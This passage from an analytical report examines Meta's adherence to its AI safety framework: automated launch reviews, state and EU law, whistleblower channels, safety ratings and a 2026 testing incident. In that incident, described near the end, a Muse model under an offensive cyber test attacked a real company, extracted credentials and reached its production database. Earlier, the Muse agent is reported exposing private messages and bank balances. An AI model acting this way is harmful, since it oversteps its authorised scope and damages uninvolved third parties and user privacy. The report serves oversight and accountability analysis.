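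A team might connect a Muse model to protein-design software and describe this in its questionnaire as a routine integration. If the AI reviewer classifies it the same way, the change may never reach the MSL specialists who would know to test the model again. Meta would then have departed from its framework unintentionally.

Meta has a good answer to the broader charge that software now decides whether its models are safe. No public evidence suggests that the automated system assigns catastrophic risk ratings or approves models, and the framework gives both jobs to named officers. Meta also did not promise that people would conduct the launch reviews, so automating them does not break a commitment. An ordinary privacy reviewer might well have missed the danger of the protein software too.

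Automation makes the launch review harder to rely on as a safeguard, because outsiders don't know how often the software misses a serious risk or whether specialists at MSL see every new use of a model. But it is not evidence that Meta disregards its framework.

Problems with Meta's Muse agent, which carries out tasks for users, suggest what a launch review can miss. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which employees worried that the agent was confusing conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agent had read messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and posted bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents.

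A widely used agent will make some mistakes even after a careful review, and it is not publicly known whether people or software reviewed this one. The faults were also far less serious than the catastrophes the framework covers. Still, the framework presents the launch review as showing that risks are under control, and employees found these faults after launch.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires some AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must cover internal governance, including how the company makes sure staff apply the rules. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within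 30 days.

Such a developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day it deploys a new frontier model, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If Meta falsely claimed to have followed its framework, California's attorney general could sue.

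SB 53 places limited constraints on developers, because each one writes its own rules and can leave much to its officers' judgement. The law does not require an independent audit, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with the $5 billion Meta agreed to pay the FTC in 2019.

Llama 4 came out almost nine months before the law took effect. Whether the law covers Muse Spark depends on how much computing its training used, which Meta does not appear to have disclosed. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the legal threshold. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. As training becomes more efficient, a model could acquire dangerous abilities and still fall below a threshold based on computing alone. Meta's own framework avoids this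 problem because it can also cover a model based on its abilities.

Meta published Muse Spark's full safety report 20 days after launch. If the model was above the threshold, that delay matters more under California law than under Meta's framework, which sets no deadline. Meta did describe its evaluations in a post on launch day, which may have been enough to comply with the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, won't add to what outsiders can find out about Meta until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks. It will also require them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

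### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began, such as Llama 4. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

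A voluntary code of practice gives companies an agreed way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter would fill some of the gaps in Meta's arrangements. Companies that sign it send a report on each systemic-risk model to the Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta declined in July 2025, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

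Kaplan objected to the code, but Meta still has to obey the Act. It can demonstrate compliance another way, and refusing to sign does not show that its tests are worse. It did, however, turn down a commitment to outside evaluation that its main American competitors accepted.

Meta's European duties also depend on how it releases a model. When it launched Muse Wonder in October 2026, it had not said whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that this choice would determine how the company files in Europe. The Act excuses open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk.

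### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders may learn of a breach only if an employee reports it, just as they learned of the automation plan from leaked documents. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager able to investigate, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

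In its 2026 framework, Meta wrote that it had a general whistleblower policy and was "developing further protocols" for reports of noncompliance with the framework. Meta published the framework more than three months after SB 53 took effect, though the general policy may already have met the law's requirements. Meta does not appear to have announced that the new protocols are finished.

The planned protection is broader than California's in one respect, because it would cover all employees who report non-compliance in good faith, whatever their job. They could report anonymously and would receive regular updates. However, every report would ultimately go to the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

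This is a serious weakness if the report concerns one of those officers. An MSL tester who believed that the Chief AI Officer had approved a model despite a failed test would be sending the complaint to the person it accused. In a small team, the officer might guess who wrote it even if it were anonymous. SB 53 has a more careful rule, under which a company's officers and directors must receive the reports at least quarterly, but one who is accused of wrongdoing is not entitled to see that report. Including the governance team helps because someone outside MSL would also know about the complaint, but Meta does not say what that team could do if the Chief AI Officer dismissed it.

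### Independent ratings

Several outside organisations grade AI developers on safety, and Meta does poorly. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gave Meta a D overall, or 1.10 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Meta had received an F in the first edition a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ in the 2025 edition. The panel graded companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

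SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well developers identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. In 2025 it gave Meta 22%, compared with 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI and 20% for Google DeepMind. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, counts how many of 100 kinds of information a company discloses. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, the year it released Llama 4 without a research paper.

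These ratings predate the 2026 framework and the Muse reports, in which Meta disclosed much more. They also measure adherence only indirectly, because graders work mostly from public documents. A company can gain marks for a strict policy it ignores, or lose them because it never publishes its careful work. Meta's low marks are good evidence that its rules and disclosures were weak compared with its competitors', but much weaker evidence that it broke its own rules. Government testers with access to the models could also check Meta's test results.

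### The testing incident of 2026

In early August 2026, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. One person familiar with the matter told The Information that the model had also changed the company's internal systems. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a security flaw in a third-party service. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, the security company it had hired to run the test.

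The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, recorded the incident with a note that Meta had not publicly confirmed which model was involved.

#### How the test went wrong

Irregular told reporters that Meta's case came from a problem in its test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that problem without naming Meta. The test was meant to measure whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a production database, which holds the company's live data. The model had to study the company's systems, find private keys, extract data and try to avoid detection inside a simulated network.

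Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company without realising that it matched a real internet domain, and they had left internet access on. In most runs, the models attacked the simulated target at the internal addresses they had received. In a few, they attacked the real domain, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Some exploited vulnerabilities, extracted credentials and reached a production database. This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, which made it hard to spot among logs full of simulated attacks.

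Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real site lacked several common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. Irregular has an interest in presenting the incident as a set-up error that it has fixed, but its explanation fits Meta's test scores. Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, a demanding attack simulation, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Muse Spark 1.1 was the model involved, it was a danger to a poorly protected company despite its very low score on a hard simulation.

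The incident also showed that a model can do damage without intending to disobey if it mistakes a real company for a simulated one. Meta's test of misaligned behaviour, on which Muse Spark 1.1 had done well, may not measure this danger properly, so a better score might not prevent such damage.

#### What Meta promised and what it published

Under the 2026 framework, Meta must promptly update a model's preparedness report if a change in circumstances materially alters the model's risk assessment. The first example given of such a change is the model's involvement in a "major incident". Meta says it has a company-wide programme for identifying incidents and reports critical ones "as appropriate", but it does not define a major or a critical incident.

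Meta could argue that this incident did not require an update. It had already concluded that it could not rule out a high cyber risk for Muse Spark 1.1 before safeguards, and a break-in during a test of offensive skills does not show that the safeguards for ordinary users failed. The case for an update is that the model attacked a real organisation that had no part in the test, which most people would call a major incident. The attack is also relevant to loss of control, a risk for which Meta had rated the model moderate or lower. Because Meta did not define "major incident", an outsider cannot show that it broke the rule.

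Meta promised to publish a report when it completed its investigation. Neither that report nor an updated preparedness report for Muse Spark 1.1 appears to be public, so the published record consists mainly of Meta's short statement and its contractor's general account.

California law probably did not require more. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their own developer. Breaking into one company's systems without injuring anyone does not obviously qualify.

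On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware sent Zuckerberg a letter asking for information that would fill much of the gap. Blunt Rochester (2026) asked whether the teams behind the tests had followed every internal approval and risk-assessment procedure, and who at Meta could authorise running a model with weaker refusals. She also requested a timeline of the incident and full transcripts of the test runs, and asked whether Meta had told any federal agency and whether any Meta model had previously gained unauthorised access to outside systems. She set a deadline of 7 September, but it is not publicly known whether Meta replied.

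On 12 October, Meta launched Muse Wonder, its next major release, and let outside developers build the model into their own software through its programming interface. The framework requires staff who assess a new model's residual risk to consider reported incidents involving other relevant models. A full preparedness report on Muse Wonder should therefore explain what Meta learned from the break-in and what it changed in its testing.
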